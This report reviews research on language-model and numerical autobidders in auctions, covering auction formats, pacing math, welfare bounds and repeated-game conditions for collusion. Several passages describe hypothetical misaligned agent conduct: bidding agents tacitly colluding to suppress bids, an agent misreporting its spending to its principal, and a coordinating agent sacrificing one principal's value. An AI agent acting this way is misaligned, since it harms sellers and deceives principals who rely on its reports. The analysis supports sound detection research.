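# Language model agents that bid for principals: do they drift toward collusion or budget misreporting?

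## Delegated bidding and the two suspected failures

An auction collects offers from would-be buyers and applies a fixed rule to decide who wins and what the winner pays. In delegated bidding, a person or firm, called the principal, has an agent make the offers. The agent can be a human broker. In online advertising, where a separate auction can run each time a user is about to see an ad, the agent is usually an autobidder, which is software that turns the principal's goal and limits into individual bids. Since late 2023, researchers have also tried large language models as bidding agents. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are trained on text and take instructions in ordinary sentences.

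Researchers suspect bidding agents of two failures. First, agents working for rival principals might come to hold their bids down together without being told to, which would reduce the seller's revenue. Second, the numbers that pass between principal, agent and auction (budgets, targets, values, amounts spent) might be false, which would harm whoever relied on them.

### Four auction formats

Whether a bid is suspiciously low depends on the rules of the auction. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder that offers its full value makes no profit and has a reason to offer less. Suppose each bidder knows only its own value, and all values between $0 and $10 are equally likely. The equilibrium bid is then (n−1)/n of the bidder's value, where n is the number of bidders. A bidder who values the item at $10 would bid $5 if there are two bidders and $8 if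 there are five. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use this formula as their benchmark in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*.

Now suppose that two bidders both value the item at $10 and know it. Either could profit by topping a lower bid by a cent, and competition drives both to $10. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, measure their language model bidders against this benchmark. So a $5 bid on a $10 item can be perfectly competitive in one experiment and half the competitive benchmark in another. (The competitive benchmark is the bid or price to expect if each bidder acted alone in a one-shot game.)

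In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $10 and $7, the winner pays $7. A bidder that cares about profit can do no better than to bid its value, whatever the others do. If an item is worth $10 to the bidder, bidding $8 only risks losing it to a rival who bids $9, when a bid of $10 would have won it for $9. Bidding $12 only adds wins in which the bidder pays more than $10.

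The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020) describes a Dutch auction as one that starts with a high price and lowers it until the object is sold. If the price falls from $15 a dollar at a time and the first bidder accepts at $8, that bidder pays $8. Everyone has to choose a stopping price without seeing anyone else's, so bidders face much the same problem as in a sealed first-price auction.

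In a double auction, competing buyers post bids, competing sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) built one for language models in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. In their version, a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 produce a trade at $93. Sellers value each lot at $80 and buyers value it at $100, and the competitive price is $90. Sellers who coordinate push the price above $90, while coordination among buyers would lower it.

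### From an instruction to a bid

Suppose an online shoe shop tells its agent to spend at most $1,000 a day and get at least $2 of sales per dollar spent. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) gives an almost identical instruction as typical of what advertisers ask for. On Google's advertising platform, the shop would enter an average daily budget of $1,000 and a target return on ad spend (ROAS) of 200%. It would also report what each sale was worth so the system could learn which searches lead to valuable orders.

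Both settings are averages, so they differ slightly from what the shop said. According to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*, most campaigns may spend up to twice the daily budget on a single day, and the firm limit is 30.4 times the daily budget in a month. The shop could therefore pay $2,000 on a busy Saturday and $30,400 over the month. According to Google's *About Target ROAS bidding*, Google tries to keep the return equal to the target. This is weaker than guaranteeing a minimum return, and it may be unwelcome to a shop that had been getting $4 per dollar.

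Written as formulas, the instruction is tidier. Number the day's auctions j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let vⱼ be the sales that the shop expects from winning auction j, let xⱼ be 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and let pⱼ be what it pays. The standard constraints, in the notation of Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by Google researchers, are:

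Budget: Σ pⱼ ≤ B, with B = $1,000

Return on spend (RoS): Σ xⱼvⱼ ≥ τ · Σ pⱼ, with τ = 2

Both limit the day's totals. Neither limits any single purchase.

The constraints still leave open what the agent should maximize. A value maximizer seeks the largest total value, Σ xⱼvⱼ, that the limits allow, and unspent money counts for nothing. A utility maximizer seeks the largest difference between value and payment, Σ (xⱼvⱼ − pⱼ). Suppose three clicks on the shop's ad would each bring $6 of sales, and the prices to win them are $1, $1 and $6.50. The utility maximizer buys the two cheap clicks and refuses the third, which costs more than it brings in. The value maximizer buys all three, since $18 of sales for $8.50 is still better than $2 per dollar. Most theory of autobidding assumes this second kind of bidder, and Aggarwal and colleagues give a practical reason: advertisers often find it hard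 to put a money value on a click or a sign-up, which a utility maximizer needs. (Economists express how much total value a market of such bidders can lose at equilibrium as a ratio, the price of anarchy.)

A numerical autobidder reaches its bids through a single number, the bid multiplier. Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints*, set out the usual method. First divide the expected sales by the target, so that a click worth $6 in sales counts as $3, the most the shop could pay if every purchase had to meet the target by itself. Call this adjusted value w. In period t the bid is

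bₜ = kₜ · wₜ, where kₜ = (1 + λₜ) / (μₜ + λₜ)

The two variables λ and μ measure how hard each constraint is pressing, and the software corrects them after every period:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ · exp(−α · (wₜxₜ − pₜ))

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ · exp(−η · (ρ − pₜ))

Here ρ is the planned spending per period, and α and η set the size of the corrections. When returns fall short of the target, λ grows and moves the multiplier toward 1, where every purchase meets the target. When spending runs ahead of plan, μ grows and lowers the multiplier toward zero.

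Balseiro and colleagues divide the day into 144 ten-minute periods, which gives the shop about $6.94 for each. If λ is 1 and μ is 0.5, the multiplier is 1.33, and the shop bids $4 for a click with an adjusted value of $3. If it then spends $10 in one period and η is 0.05, μ rises to about 0.58. With λ unchanged, its next bid for a click with the same adjusted value falls to $3.79. The method suits second-price auctions. Google moved its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and in those the best bid is not a fixed multiple of value.

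The software caps every bid at the money left in the budget, so it can't overspend, but it can miss the return target. In simulations of 10,000 campaigns modelled on real auction data, Balseiro and colleagues' best-coordinated algorithm met the return target in 62% of campaigns, and either met it or missed it by no more than 5% in 71%. A missed target is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong with an agent. Lucier and colleagues describe a stricter design that computes one bid for each constraint and places the smaller. They prove that in their model the bidder never breaks either limit.

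### How a language model bids

A language model bidder works from a text prompt instead of a multiplier. In the design that Fish and colleagues use, each round begins with a fresh prompt. It first states the goal in lay terms, which is to place bids that "maximize the user's profit in the long run". It then gives the value of the item, two files of notes that the model wrote in the previous round (one for plans, one for insights), and a table of up to 100 past rounds. For each round, the table shows the agent's bid, whether it won, what it paid and earned, and either the winning bid or the lowest bid that would have been enough. The model fills in a form with its observations, new plans, new insights, and finally a bid, which should be "just the number". Ordinary software extracts the number and submits it. If the reply does not fit the form, the software prompts the model again, up to ten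 times.

One sample prompt shows an agent two rounds into a run with an item worth $1.00. The agent had bid $0.90 and won, then learned that $0.30 would have been enough. In its notes, it concluded that competition was weak and proposed a much lower bid. It then bid $0.40 and lost to a bid of $0.50. The prompt included all of this history when the model chose its third bid.

The notes matter because the model has no memory between calls. Fish and colleagues tested their effect in a simpler task, in which GPT-4 set a price as a monopolist. It settled on the best price in 12 of 12 runs with its notes, and in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them between rounds. Agrawal and colleagues' traders also have a lasting memory and a strategy scratchpad, and in the basic version sellers can message each other.

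This agent is easier to instruct than the numerical autobidder but harder to predict. Balseiro and colleagues can prove bounds on how far their algorithm will miss its target because its state is two numbers with known update rules. A language model's state is several pages of text, the same prompt can produce different bids, and a change of wording can shift behaviour. The numerical system also has code that caps the bid at the remaining budget, while the language model agent's budget is a sentence in its prompt. Unless someone adds a check outside the model, that sentence limits spending only to the extent that the model follows it.

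Fish and colleagues also ask their agents for profit, which makes them utility maximizers, while the typical advertising autobidder maximizes value. Theorems about one do not necessarily apply to the other. Outsiders also can't easily tell which technology a commercial bidder uses. Google, for example, credits the bidding to "Google's AI" on its help page, which leaves open what part, if any, a language model plays.

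### Where a number can be false

Misreporting is a false statement of a value, budget, target or amount spent. It can happen at three points.

The principal can misreport to its own agent. The shop might demand $3 of sales per dollar of ad spending when it would accept $2, hoping for cheaper clicks, or inflate the value of its sales so that the agent bids more. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) argues that a platform that sees all the data can work out what showing an ad is worth to an advertiser. If so, the settings are the main thing the advertiser can still misstate.

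Even an honest advertiser may struggle to say what the true setting is. In August 2026 Google changed how it treats budget-limited campaigns that beat their targets. In the company's example, quoted by the trade publication Search Engine Roundtable, a campaign with a target of $10 per sale that has been achieving $5 will now move closer to $10, and an advertiser who wants to stay at $5 should enter $5. An advertiser whose real limit was $10 now does better to enter a different number.

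The agent can also misreport to the auction or to a counterparty, for instance by telling a seller that its client has $50 left when the client has $500. In a first-price auction, a bid of $8 for an item the client values at $10 is an offer and makes no claim about value, so it isn't a misreport. But the rules of a second-price auction give bidders an incentive to reveal their values, and economists treat a bid below value there as an untruthful report.

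Finally, the agent can misreport to its principal, for example by spending $1,100 and reporting $950, or by claiming a return it did not achieve. The shop can count its own sales, but it depends on the bidder's report to know what happened in thousands of small auctions. If the bidder is a language model, that report may be free text, and an error in it may come from bad arithmetic as easily as from something like concealment. A false figure harms the principal in both cases, but the two causes need different remedies.

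### Coordination, collusion and plain error

Rivals collude explicitly when they use messages to agree on bids, prices or turns. They coordinate tacitly when, without any agreement or messages, they hold bids or prices at levels that favour them all. The distinction is not always clear, because a bid can itself carry a message. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) recounts that bidders in early US radio spectrum auctions signalled to each other in the last digits of their bids. A bid of $1,000,047 could, for example, draw a rival's attention to licence number 47.

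Studies of AI agents differ on what counts as collusion. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) cites a definition that requires an agreement, tacit or explicit. Agrawal and colleagues look for signs of coordination in the agents' reasoning as well as prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as learning algorithms producing better results for the firms than competition would, without a human having designed them to do so. Researchers can apply this outcome test without deciding what a language model intends, but it can count a mistake as collusion.

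Such mistakes are common. Shah and colleagues had five models bid in second-price auctions, where the best bid is the bidder's own value. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama-3-8B mostly bid below it, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too high, as people tend to, and the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly right. A seller facing the first three would have seen low bids and low revenue without any collusion. This report therefore uses "bid suppression" for any bidding below the competitive benchmark, whatever the cause, although Agrawal and colleagues reserve the term for deliberate restraint. To establish that bid suppression is coordinated, a researcher has to show that the low bids depend on what rivals do, for example that they disappear when the rival competes hard.

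Drift is movement over repeated rounds, without instruction, away from competitive bidding or the principal's limits. An agent that starts at the benchmark and bids lower over 200 rounds has drifted, but one that bids 20% too low from the first round on has a different fault. Both can have the same average bid over a whole run, so that average can't be used to distinguish them.

Bidding also differs from price-setting, which many of the best-known experiments study. Sellers who coordinate raise the prices customers pay, while buyers who coordinate lower what the seller receives. The incentives are related, but a model that keeps prices high in a simulated shop may not keep bids low in an auction.

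### Faithfulness and competition are different tests

A faithful bidder pursues its principal's stated goal, keeps the stated limits and reports truthfully to the principal. Nothing in that definition protects the seller. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly in first-price auctions for an item that both principals value at $10. If both bid $10, neither principal earns anything and the seller collects $10. If both bid $6 and a coin toss breaks the tie, each principal earns $2 a round on average and the seller collects $4 less. Either agent could take nearly the whole $4 profit in any one round by bidding $6.01. An agent that holds back because it expects the rival to retaliate is following its prompt to maximize long-run profit. A principal who audits the agent will find that it pursued the goal, stayed within budget and reported accurately.

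An agent can also misreport its spending without colluding. If it bids $10 every time, overruns its budget and misstates what it spent, it has not softened competition, and the seller benefits from its bids. Measuring only seller revenue would therefore miss this failure, and collusion would look like good performance in an experiment that measured only the principal's profit.

A principal risks legal trouble as well as lost profit. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He was speaking about pricing technology, but a shop would have the same difficulty explaining its conduct if its bidding agent had tacitly colluded with a competitor's.

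## Theory of value-maximizing bidders, with and without coordination

Detecting collusion between two bidding agents requires comparing their bids with what they would have bid without coordinating. This comparison is difficult for value maximizers because, even without coordination, they can waste half the value in a market, and the same two bidders can leave the seller with either a good price or almost nothing.

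### Measuring the loss

Economists usually judge an auction by the total value that the winners get. That measure works badly when bidders have limits, because an advertiser with $1,000 cannot compete for $50,000 worth of clicks however much it wants them. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore use liquid welfare, which caps each bidder's value at what the bidder could pay under its constraints:

Liquid welfare = Σᵢ min{Bᵢ, (Σⱼ xᵢⱼvᵢⱼ) / τᵢ}

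Here i indexes the bidders and j the auctions. The shoe shop has a budget of $1,000 and wants $2 of sales per dollar spent. If its ads bring in $1,600 of sales, it adds $800 to liquid welfare. If they bring in $3,000, it adds only $1,000, because its contribution is capped at its budget. A bidder that stays within its budget and meets its return target can't pay more than its own term in the sum, so if all bidders do this, the seller's revenue can't exceed liquid welfare.

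In an equilibrium, no bidder can get more value by changing its bids unless it breaks one of its limits. The price of anarchy is the highest possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare of the worst equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 2 means that the worst equilibrium has half the highest possible liquid welfare. Some papers report the inverse, so 1/2 in those papers is the same result as 2 here.

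The examples below use a return target of τ = 1, so a bidder's total payment may not exceed its total value. Most of the examples have no budgets, and in those liquid welfare equals total value.

### Half the value lost without collusion

*Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two second-price auctions that reduces to the following case. Bidder 1 values item A at $1 and item B at a tiny amount, here one cent. Bidder 2 values A at $0 and B at $1.

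| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | $1.00 | $0.01 |
| Bidder 2 | $0.00 | $1.00 |

The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of $2. Suppose bidder 1 uses a bid multiplier of 101 and bidder 2 a multiplier of 1. Bidder 1 bids $101 for A and $1.01 for B, bidder 2 bids nothing for A and $1 for B, and bidder 1 wins both. It gets A free, since nobody else bid for it, and pays $1 for B. It has spent $1 and received $1.01 of value, which satisfies its RoS constraint. Getting A free left enough slack in the constraint for bidder 1 to pay $1 for an item it values at $0.01.

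These bids are an equilibrium because neither bidder can do better. Bidder 1 already wins both items, which is the most value it can get. To win B, bidder 2 would have to outbid $1.01 and then pay $1.01 for an item worth $1, which would violate its constraint. The total value is $1.01, when it could have been $2, and the ratio between the two approaches 2 as ε shrinks toward zero. A utility maximizer in bidder 1's place would not have bought B, because it would lose 99 cents on the purchase.

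The same bidders also have an efficient equilibrium. If bidder 1 uses a multiplier of 1 and bidder 2 a multiplier of 2, each wins the item it values most. Bidder 1 would have to pay $2 to win B, more than the $1.01 that both items together are worth to it, so it doesn't try. But bidder 2 pays only one cent for B, and the seller's revenue falls from $1 to $0.01. Although neither equilibrium involves collusion, a seller who saw only its revenue would find the efficient one far more suspicious than the wasteful one.

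In second-price auctions for single items, the total value realized is at least half of the best possible, as long as nobody bids below value. Three of the survey's authors proved this in 2019, and Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) give the argument in a few lines in *Efficiency of the Generalized Second-Price Auction for Value Maximizers*. Call the bidder who values an item most its rightful winner. If the rightful winner gets the item, its full value is realized. If someone else gets it, they pay at least the rightful winner's bid, which is at least the rightful winner's value. So every item contributes at least its best possible value to either the total value or the total payments. Total payments can't exceed total value because every bidder meets its constraint, so the best possible value is at most twice the value realized. In the bad equilibrium above, item A contributes its dollar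 as value and item B contributes its dollar as a payment.

The assumption that nobody bids below value is natural for a lone value maximizer, because in a second-price auction a multiplier below 1 only makes the bidder lose items it could have bought within its constraint. But bid suppression means bidding below value, so the guarantee does not cover it. Suppose a bidder who values an item at one cent bids $10, and a bidder who values it at $1 bids nothing. The first bidder wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay $10 to win, so the outcome is stable, and 99% of the value is lost. The loss approaches 100% as the winner's value approaches zero.

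### First-price auctions and ads with several slots

First-price auctions have a different bad equilibrium. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, describe a bidder who wins an item worth $1 for nothing, then bids $1 on another item that is worthless to it. The rival values that second item at just under $1 and can't afford to outbid. The winner gains nothing by this purchase, but for a value maximizer the wasted dollar isn't a loss either, so it has no reason to stop. The paper also sets the two formats side by side for different mixes of bidders. As ratios, the prices of anarchy are:

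| Bidders | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Only utility maximizers | 1 | about 1.16 |
| Both kinds | 2 | about 2.18 |
| Only value maximizers | 2 | 2 |

Value maximizers account for nearly all of the loss, and the choice of format for very little.

The bad first-price equilibrium depends on the winner using a different multiplier for each item. Under uniform bidding, where a bidder uses one multiplier for all items, the winner would bid zero for the item it doesn't want. Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that uniform bidding removes the loss when there are no budgets. A first-price winner pays its bid, so a bidder with multiplier m pays m times the value it wins. To satisfy its constraint, a bidder that wins anything needs m to be at most 1, so no winning bid can exceed the winner's value. The bidder who values an item most can therefore always win it with a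 multiplier of 1, keep everything it already had, and still pay no more than its total value. In equilibrium it does so, and every item goes to the bidder who values it most.

By the same reasoning, a bidder with a return target of 2 can't use a multiplier above one half. A bid of $5 on a $10 item may therefore reflect only a return target, which is one reason first-price revenue can be low without collusion.

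This result does not hold when bidders have budgets. *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints* (Liaw, Mehta and Zhu, 2023) finds that the price of anarchy under uniform bidding rises to n, the number of bidders. Suppose the shoe shop has $1,000 and wants two blocks of ads that it values at $1,000 each, while rivals bid $600 for each block. A multiplier of 0.59 wins neither block, while 0.61 wins both for $1,220, which exceeds the shop's budget. If the shop could bid separately on each block, it could offer $601 for one and ignore the other.

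Liaw and colleagues' worst case is n even without uniform bidding. Suppose n bidders each have a budget of $1 and value a single ad at $n. Giving each a 1/n chance of winning yields liquid welfare of $n, while giving the ad to one bidder yields only $1, because that bidder's budget caps its value. The example requires an ad worth more than a bidder's whole budget, which is rare when one auction sells one impression. If no single ad is worth more than any bidder's budget, the bound returns to 2. Some auction formats avoid the problem. *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) proves a bound of 2.188, which budgets do not raise, for auctions that sell several identical units at one common price, provided that bidders name one price per unit and do not overbid.

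Search pages often sell several ad slots at once through a generalized second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second slot, and each pays the bid just below its own for every click. Deng and colleagues (2023) show that this format can lose almost all of the achievable value when bidders are value maximizers. Suppose the second slot gets hardly any clicks, and the advertiser who values clicks most holds it with a low bid. The top slot goes to an advertiser who barely values it but has bid very high, and who pays only the low bid beneath. To take the top slot, the advertiser in the second slot would have to pay that very high bid, which is more than the slot is worth to it, so nothing changes. Bidding low isn't as obviously foolish here as it would be with one slot, because a cheap lower slot can be a good buy. Deng and colleagues consider the extreme case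 unlikely in practice. The guaranteed share of the achievable value is higher when click rates fall more gradually from slot to slot.

The results above assume that bidders have reached an equilibrium, but real bidders keep adjusting. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper et al., 2025) extends the first-price bounds of 2 and 2.18 to coarse correlated equilibria. In these patterns of play, bids may be correlated, but no bidder would do better by committing to one fixed strategy. Learning algorithms that keep their regret low end up in such patterns. The bound stays at 2 even when bidders care somewhat about cost, as long as none of them counts a dollar spent as a loss of more than about 79 cents.

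A seller can also change the auction to reduce the loss. Deng and colleagues (2021) rank bidders by their bid plus a boost of c times their value, then subtract the winner's boost from its price. In the two-item example with c = 1, bidder 1 would have to pay $1.99 for item B, more than its total value, so the bad equilibrium disappears. In general, the guaranteed share of the best possible welfare rises from 1/2 to (c+1)/(c+2), which is 2/3 when c = 1. To set the boost, the seller must estimate what each bidder's ads are worth, and a very large boost drives the seller's revenue toward zero.

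### Erratic bids and hard-to-find equilibria

Nothing guarantees that autobidders reach an equilibrium at all. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, study bidders that follow a simple rule after each round:

new multiplier = m · exp(η · (value won − amount paid))

A bidder raises its multiplier when it pays less than the value it wins and lowers it when it pays more. The learning rate η sets how strongly it reacts. In the paper's smallest example, bidder 1 values item A at 2 and item B at 1, and bidder 2 has the reverse values. If both start with the same multiplier m, each wins its favourite item and pays the other's bid of m. Each bidder's next multiplier is therefore m · exp(η(2 − m)).

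With η at 0.9, the multipliers settle at 2. With η at about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), they can alternate forever between 1 and 3. Both bidders triple their bids together in one round and cut them to a third in the next. Each pays 1 and 3 in turn for an item worth 2, so on average it meets its constraint exactly. Each bidder is only correcting its own last error, but an investigator might well mistake the pattern for an agreement to alternate between soft and hard competition. Above η of about 1.61, the system is provably chaotic, with cycles of every length alongside paths that never settle into a cycle.

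This example is fragile. Its learning rates are large compared with the usual choice, which Aggarwal and colleagues put at around one divided by the square root of the number of auctions, or 0.01 for 10,000 auctions. If multipliers cannot fall below 1, the chaos disappears and only a two-round cycle remains. Average revenue and welfare stay at their equilibrium level of 4 throughout, so the seller would lose nothing on average.

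Two further results in the paper are harder to dismiss. One lets the multipliers change continuously, which removes the learning rate. The paper proves that autobidders in a specially built market can imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages, to any desired accuracy. In a numerical test, small differences in the starting point doubled about every five units of the model's time. The market's extra bidders and finely tuned reserve prices (minimum prices set by the seller) are contrived, so the result shows that this behavior is possible but not how often it occurs.

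The other result involves a single autobidder that faces only reserve prices. With a high enough learning rate, its multiplier also becomes chaotic, and here average revenue and welfare fall well below their equilibrium levels. Because this bidder has no rival to collude with, erratic bids and poor revenue, even together, are not enough to show collusion.

*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient method can compute the best equilibrium for every market unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. An investigator who instead wants to treat any shortfall from that equilibrium as evidence may therefore be unable to compute it. Every equilibrium of second-price autobidders with RoS constraints delivers at least half of the best possible welfare, but deciding whether some equilibrium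 delivers even slightly more than half is NP-hard. The result for revenue is stronger, since no efficient method can guarantee an approximation within any fixed factor.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an auction. A bidder with a very high multiplier stands for "true" and one with a multiplier near 1 for "false", and small groups of items link the bidders so that their multipliers follow the puzzle's rules. The auction includes a copy of the two-item example above for each clause. If the clause is true, one bidder pays full price for an item and has no slack left. If the clause is false, that bidder gets the item almost free and uses the slack to take another item from someone who values it far more. A high-welfare equilibrium exists only if many clauses can be true at once, so finding one means solving the puzzle.

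Finding a good equilibrium in these constructed markets is hard, although finding some equilibrium is easy. The theorem covers the hardest cases, and an actual ad market with millions of small bidders may well be easier. Still, if a platform with full information can't always identify the good equilibrium, it is no surprise when independent bidders miss it.

Strange bids from a numerical autobidder can be checked against its update rule. Even when chaos prevents forecasts far into the future, the rule still determines the next step. Someone with the software's logs can use each round's value and payment to compute the next multiplier, then check whether the bidder used it. A departure from the rule that depends on a rival's behaviour would be much stronger evidence of coordination than a cycle or a period of low revenue.

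### When rivals can sustain a low price

Real coordination requires that each bidder have a reason to keep its bid low. Repeated-game theory gives the standard condition for this, which is easiest to derive for utility maximizers. The earlier first-price example, in which two agents both bid $6 for a $10 item, generalizes to N bidders who each value the item at v and bid b. If ties are broken at random, each bidder earns (v − b)/N per round on average.

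A bidder that cheats by bidding a cent more earns almost the full v − b in that round. Assume that the others respond by bidding v forever after, so that the cheater never earns anything again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a bidder gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. It can reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be a next round. Holding back is worth (v − b)/N now, δ times as much next round, δ² times as much in the round after, and so on. The sum is (v − b)/(N(1 − δ)). Cheating is worth v − b. So a bidder does at least as well by holding back if

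(v − b) / (N(1 − δ)) ≥ v − b, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

δ must be at least 0.5 with two bidders, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. If δ is the chance of another round, the bidders must expect to meet at least N times. More bidders make the arrangement harder to sustain because each one's share of the profit shrinks while the gain from cheating stays the same. The minimum δ doesn't depend on the bid b, so bidders patient enough to sustain a small discount could also sustain a bid close to zero.

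The bidders could also take turns winning. With two bidders, the one whose turn it is to wait can either cheat and win now, or wait and win every other round starting with the next. Waiting is worthwhile only if δ/(1 − δ²) is at least 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62. Taking turns requires more patience than splitting ties at random, but it lets a bidder easily see when its rival has won out of turn.

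Collusion is harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If the others take k rounds to notice, the cheater collects the full profit k times, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N. Two bidders who need ten rounds to detect cheating must have δ of at least 0.93. A bidder that learns only whether it won can't tell whether it lost a tie on a coin toss or a rival bid a cent more. The agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments see the winning bid after a loss, so they can detect cheating immediately.

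The condition determines when a low price can last. It doesn't imply that bidders will reach one, because bidding v in every round is also an equilibrium at any δ. If everyone knows which round is the last, the argument fails. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone bids v there. That removes the threat of punishment in the round before, so everyone bids v in that round too, and so on back to the first round.

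Value maximizers in this market would have no reason to join the group, because it wins one item worth v per round whatever it pays. Savings help them only if they can spend them on something else, such as buying other items or outbidding an outside bidder.

### A coalition of value maximizers

*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside bidder. Its model is meant for an agency that bids for several advertisers, or one large advertiser whose campaigns compete for the same ad slots. In both cases, one planner controls all the bids, so coordination doesn't depend on the members' patience or on threats between them.

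The model is a second-price auction repeated for T rounds. In each round, each of the N members draws a value from the same distribution, and an outside bid d comes from another distribution. If the members bid independently, each uses an algorithm that bids at least the member's value. A typical one is the multiplier rule from the previous section without a budget, which bids (1 + 1/λ) times the value. If they coordinate, the member with the highest value in that round bids using the same algorithm, and the others bid zero.

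Suppose four members have values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the outside bid is 0.5. With everyone bidding at least their value, the top member would pay at least 0.7. With the others silent it pays 0.5. The coalition saves the amount by which its second-highest value exceeds the outside bid. There is also a risk. If the outside bid is 0.95, a top member that bids above its value may win and pay 0.95 for something worth 0.9. The authors combine the two effects in one number, where v₁ is the highest and v₂ the second-highest value in the coalition:

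Δ = E[max(v₂ − d, 0) − max(d − v₁, 0)]

The first part is the expected saving, and the second is the most that overbidding can cost. If Δ is at least zero, every member's expected total of value minus payment rises by at least TΔ/N, whatever overbidding algorithm the members use. If Δ is negative, coordination hurts them all under at least one overbidding algorithm.

The proof compares independent overbidding and coordination with truthful bidding. In a second-price auction, no member can earn more than it would by bidding its value, so independent overbidding does no better than truthful bidding. Coordination earns the coalition at least Δ more per round than truthful bidding does. Since all members draw their values from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest value, and its expected share of Δ is Δ/N.

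For four members, with all values and the outside bid spread evenly between 0 and 1, Δ comes to 1/6. The expected saving is half the average of v₂², or 0.2. The expected cost of overbidding is half the average of (1 − v₁)², or 1/30. The difference is 1/6, so each member gains at least 1/24 per round, which is about 167 over 4,000 rounds. For N members under the same assumptions the calculation gives

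Δ = (N − 2) / (2(N + 2))

This is zero for two members, 1/10 for three and 1/6 for four, and it approaches 1/2 for very large groups. Here a larger group gains more in total from coordinating, the opposite of the pattern in the patience condition, because a planner removes the temptation to cheat and a larger group has more internal competition to eliminate.

Higher utility creates slack in a value maximizer's RoS constraint, and the algorithm uses that slack to bid higher, even though utility isn't itself the bidder's goal. Guan and colleagues prove that for a wide class of such algorithms, coordination never lowers the coalition's total value in the long run, even if Δ is negative. If Δ is at least zero, the multipliers grow without limit and no other way of coordinating gets the coalition more value.

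In their simulations, coordination cut a four-member coalition's average payment per round by 41%, from 0.851 to 0.498. These figures are the coalition's value minus its utility. Coordination raised its average value per round from 0.774 to 0.800, which is what it would get by winning every round, and its utility from −0.077 to 0.302. The outside bidder won almost nothing. Because the one active member bid far above its value, the sign of collusion was the other members' lack of bids rather than low winning bids.

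Another test used prices from iPinYou, a public dataset of Chinese ad auctions. The coalition's value rose from 0.620 to 0.928 per round, but its payments also rose, from 0.660 to 0.773, because it won far more often. Lower spending is therefore not a reliable sign of coordination either. The data contain only winning prices, so the members' values were drawn at random from those prices, and the outside bids were also generated from them. The test gives some evidence about coordination at realistic price levels, but none about whether any advertisers on iPinYou coordinated.

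### A coordinating agent can fail its own principal

Every member is guaranteed to gain only if all members have the same value distribution. When distributions differ, Guan and colleagues guarantee only that the coalition's total utility rises by at least ΔT and, under a further condition, that its total value does not fall. Some members may rarely have the highest value, so the planner would rarely let them bid.

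The same rule can leave a member worse off in the two-item example. If bidder 1 values item B at $0.40 instead of one cent, it can still win both items when bidding alone, getting $1.40 of value for a payment of $1. Under the coordination rule, it must leave B to bidder 2, which raises total value from $1.40 to $2 but reduces bidder 1's value from $1.40 to $1. Bidder 1's principal asked for as much value as possible within the return target, but receives 29% less than the agent could have obtained.

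The gains to divide may also be small. In one of the simulations with unequal members, coordination raised the total value of two bidders only from 0.715 to 0.718 per round. With so little added, one member can gain much only at the other's expense. The paper notes that members could share the extra utility, but that requires side payments, and an advertiser who doesn't know that its agency is coordinating can't ask for one.

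This kind of coordination therefore harms the seller and can also violate the definition of a faithful bidder, because an agency that bids for two rivals must decide whose instructions to compromise. Its rule also relies on knowing each member's true value, and a member whose bids the planner keeps suppressing has a reason to exaggerate that value. Even a lone advertiser may not benefit from honesty, since *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) gives a case where an advertiser wins fewer auctions after relaxing its cost target.

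### Where the theory stops short of language models

The theorems describe bidders that respond optimally, follow a known update rule or keep their regret low. Nobody has proved that a language model working from a prompt does any of these. The guarantee of half the best welfare in second-price auctions holds only if no one bids below value, but three of the five models that Shah and colleagues tested mostly bid below value. Such bidders could produce results worse than the bound without acting strategically.

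The patience condition is also hard to apply to language models, because an experimenter cannot look up a model's discount factor δ, and an instruction to maximize profit "in the long run" does not specify one. The condition still suggests experiments. If agents bid low to avoid retaliation, they should bid higher when there are more bidders, when cheating is harder to see, or when the prompt announces a last round. An agent that bids just as low in a single auction against strangers is doing so for some other reason, perhaps caution learned in training.

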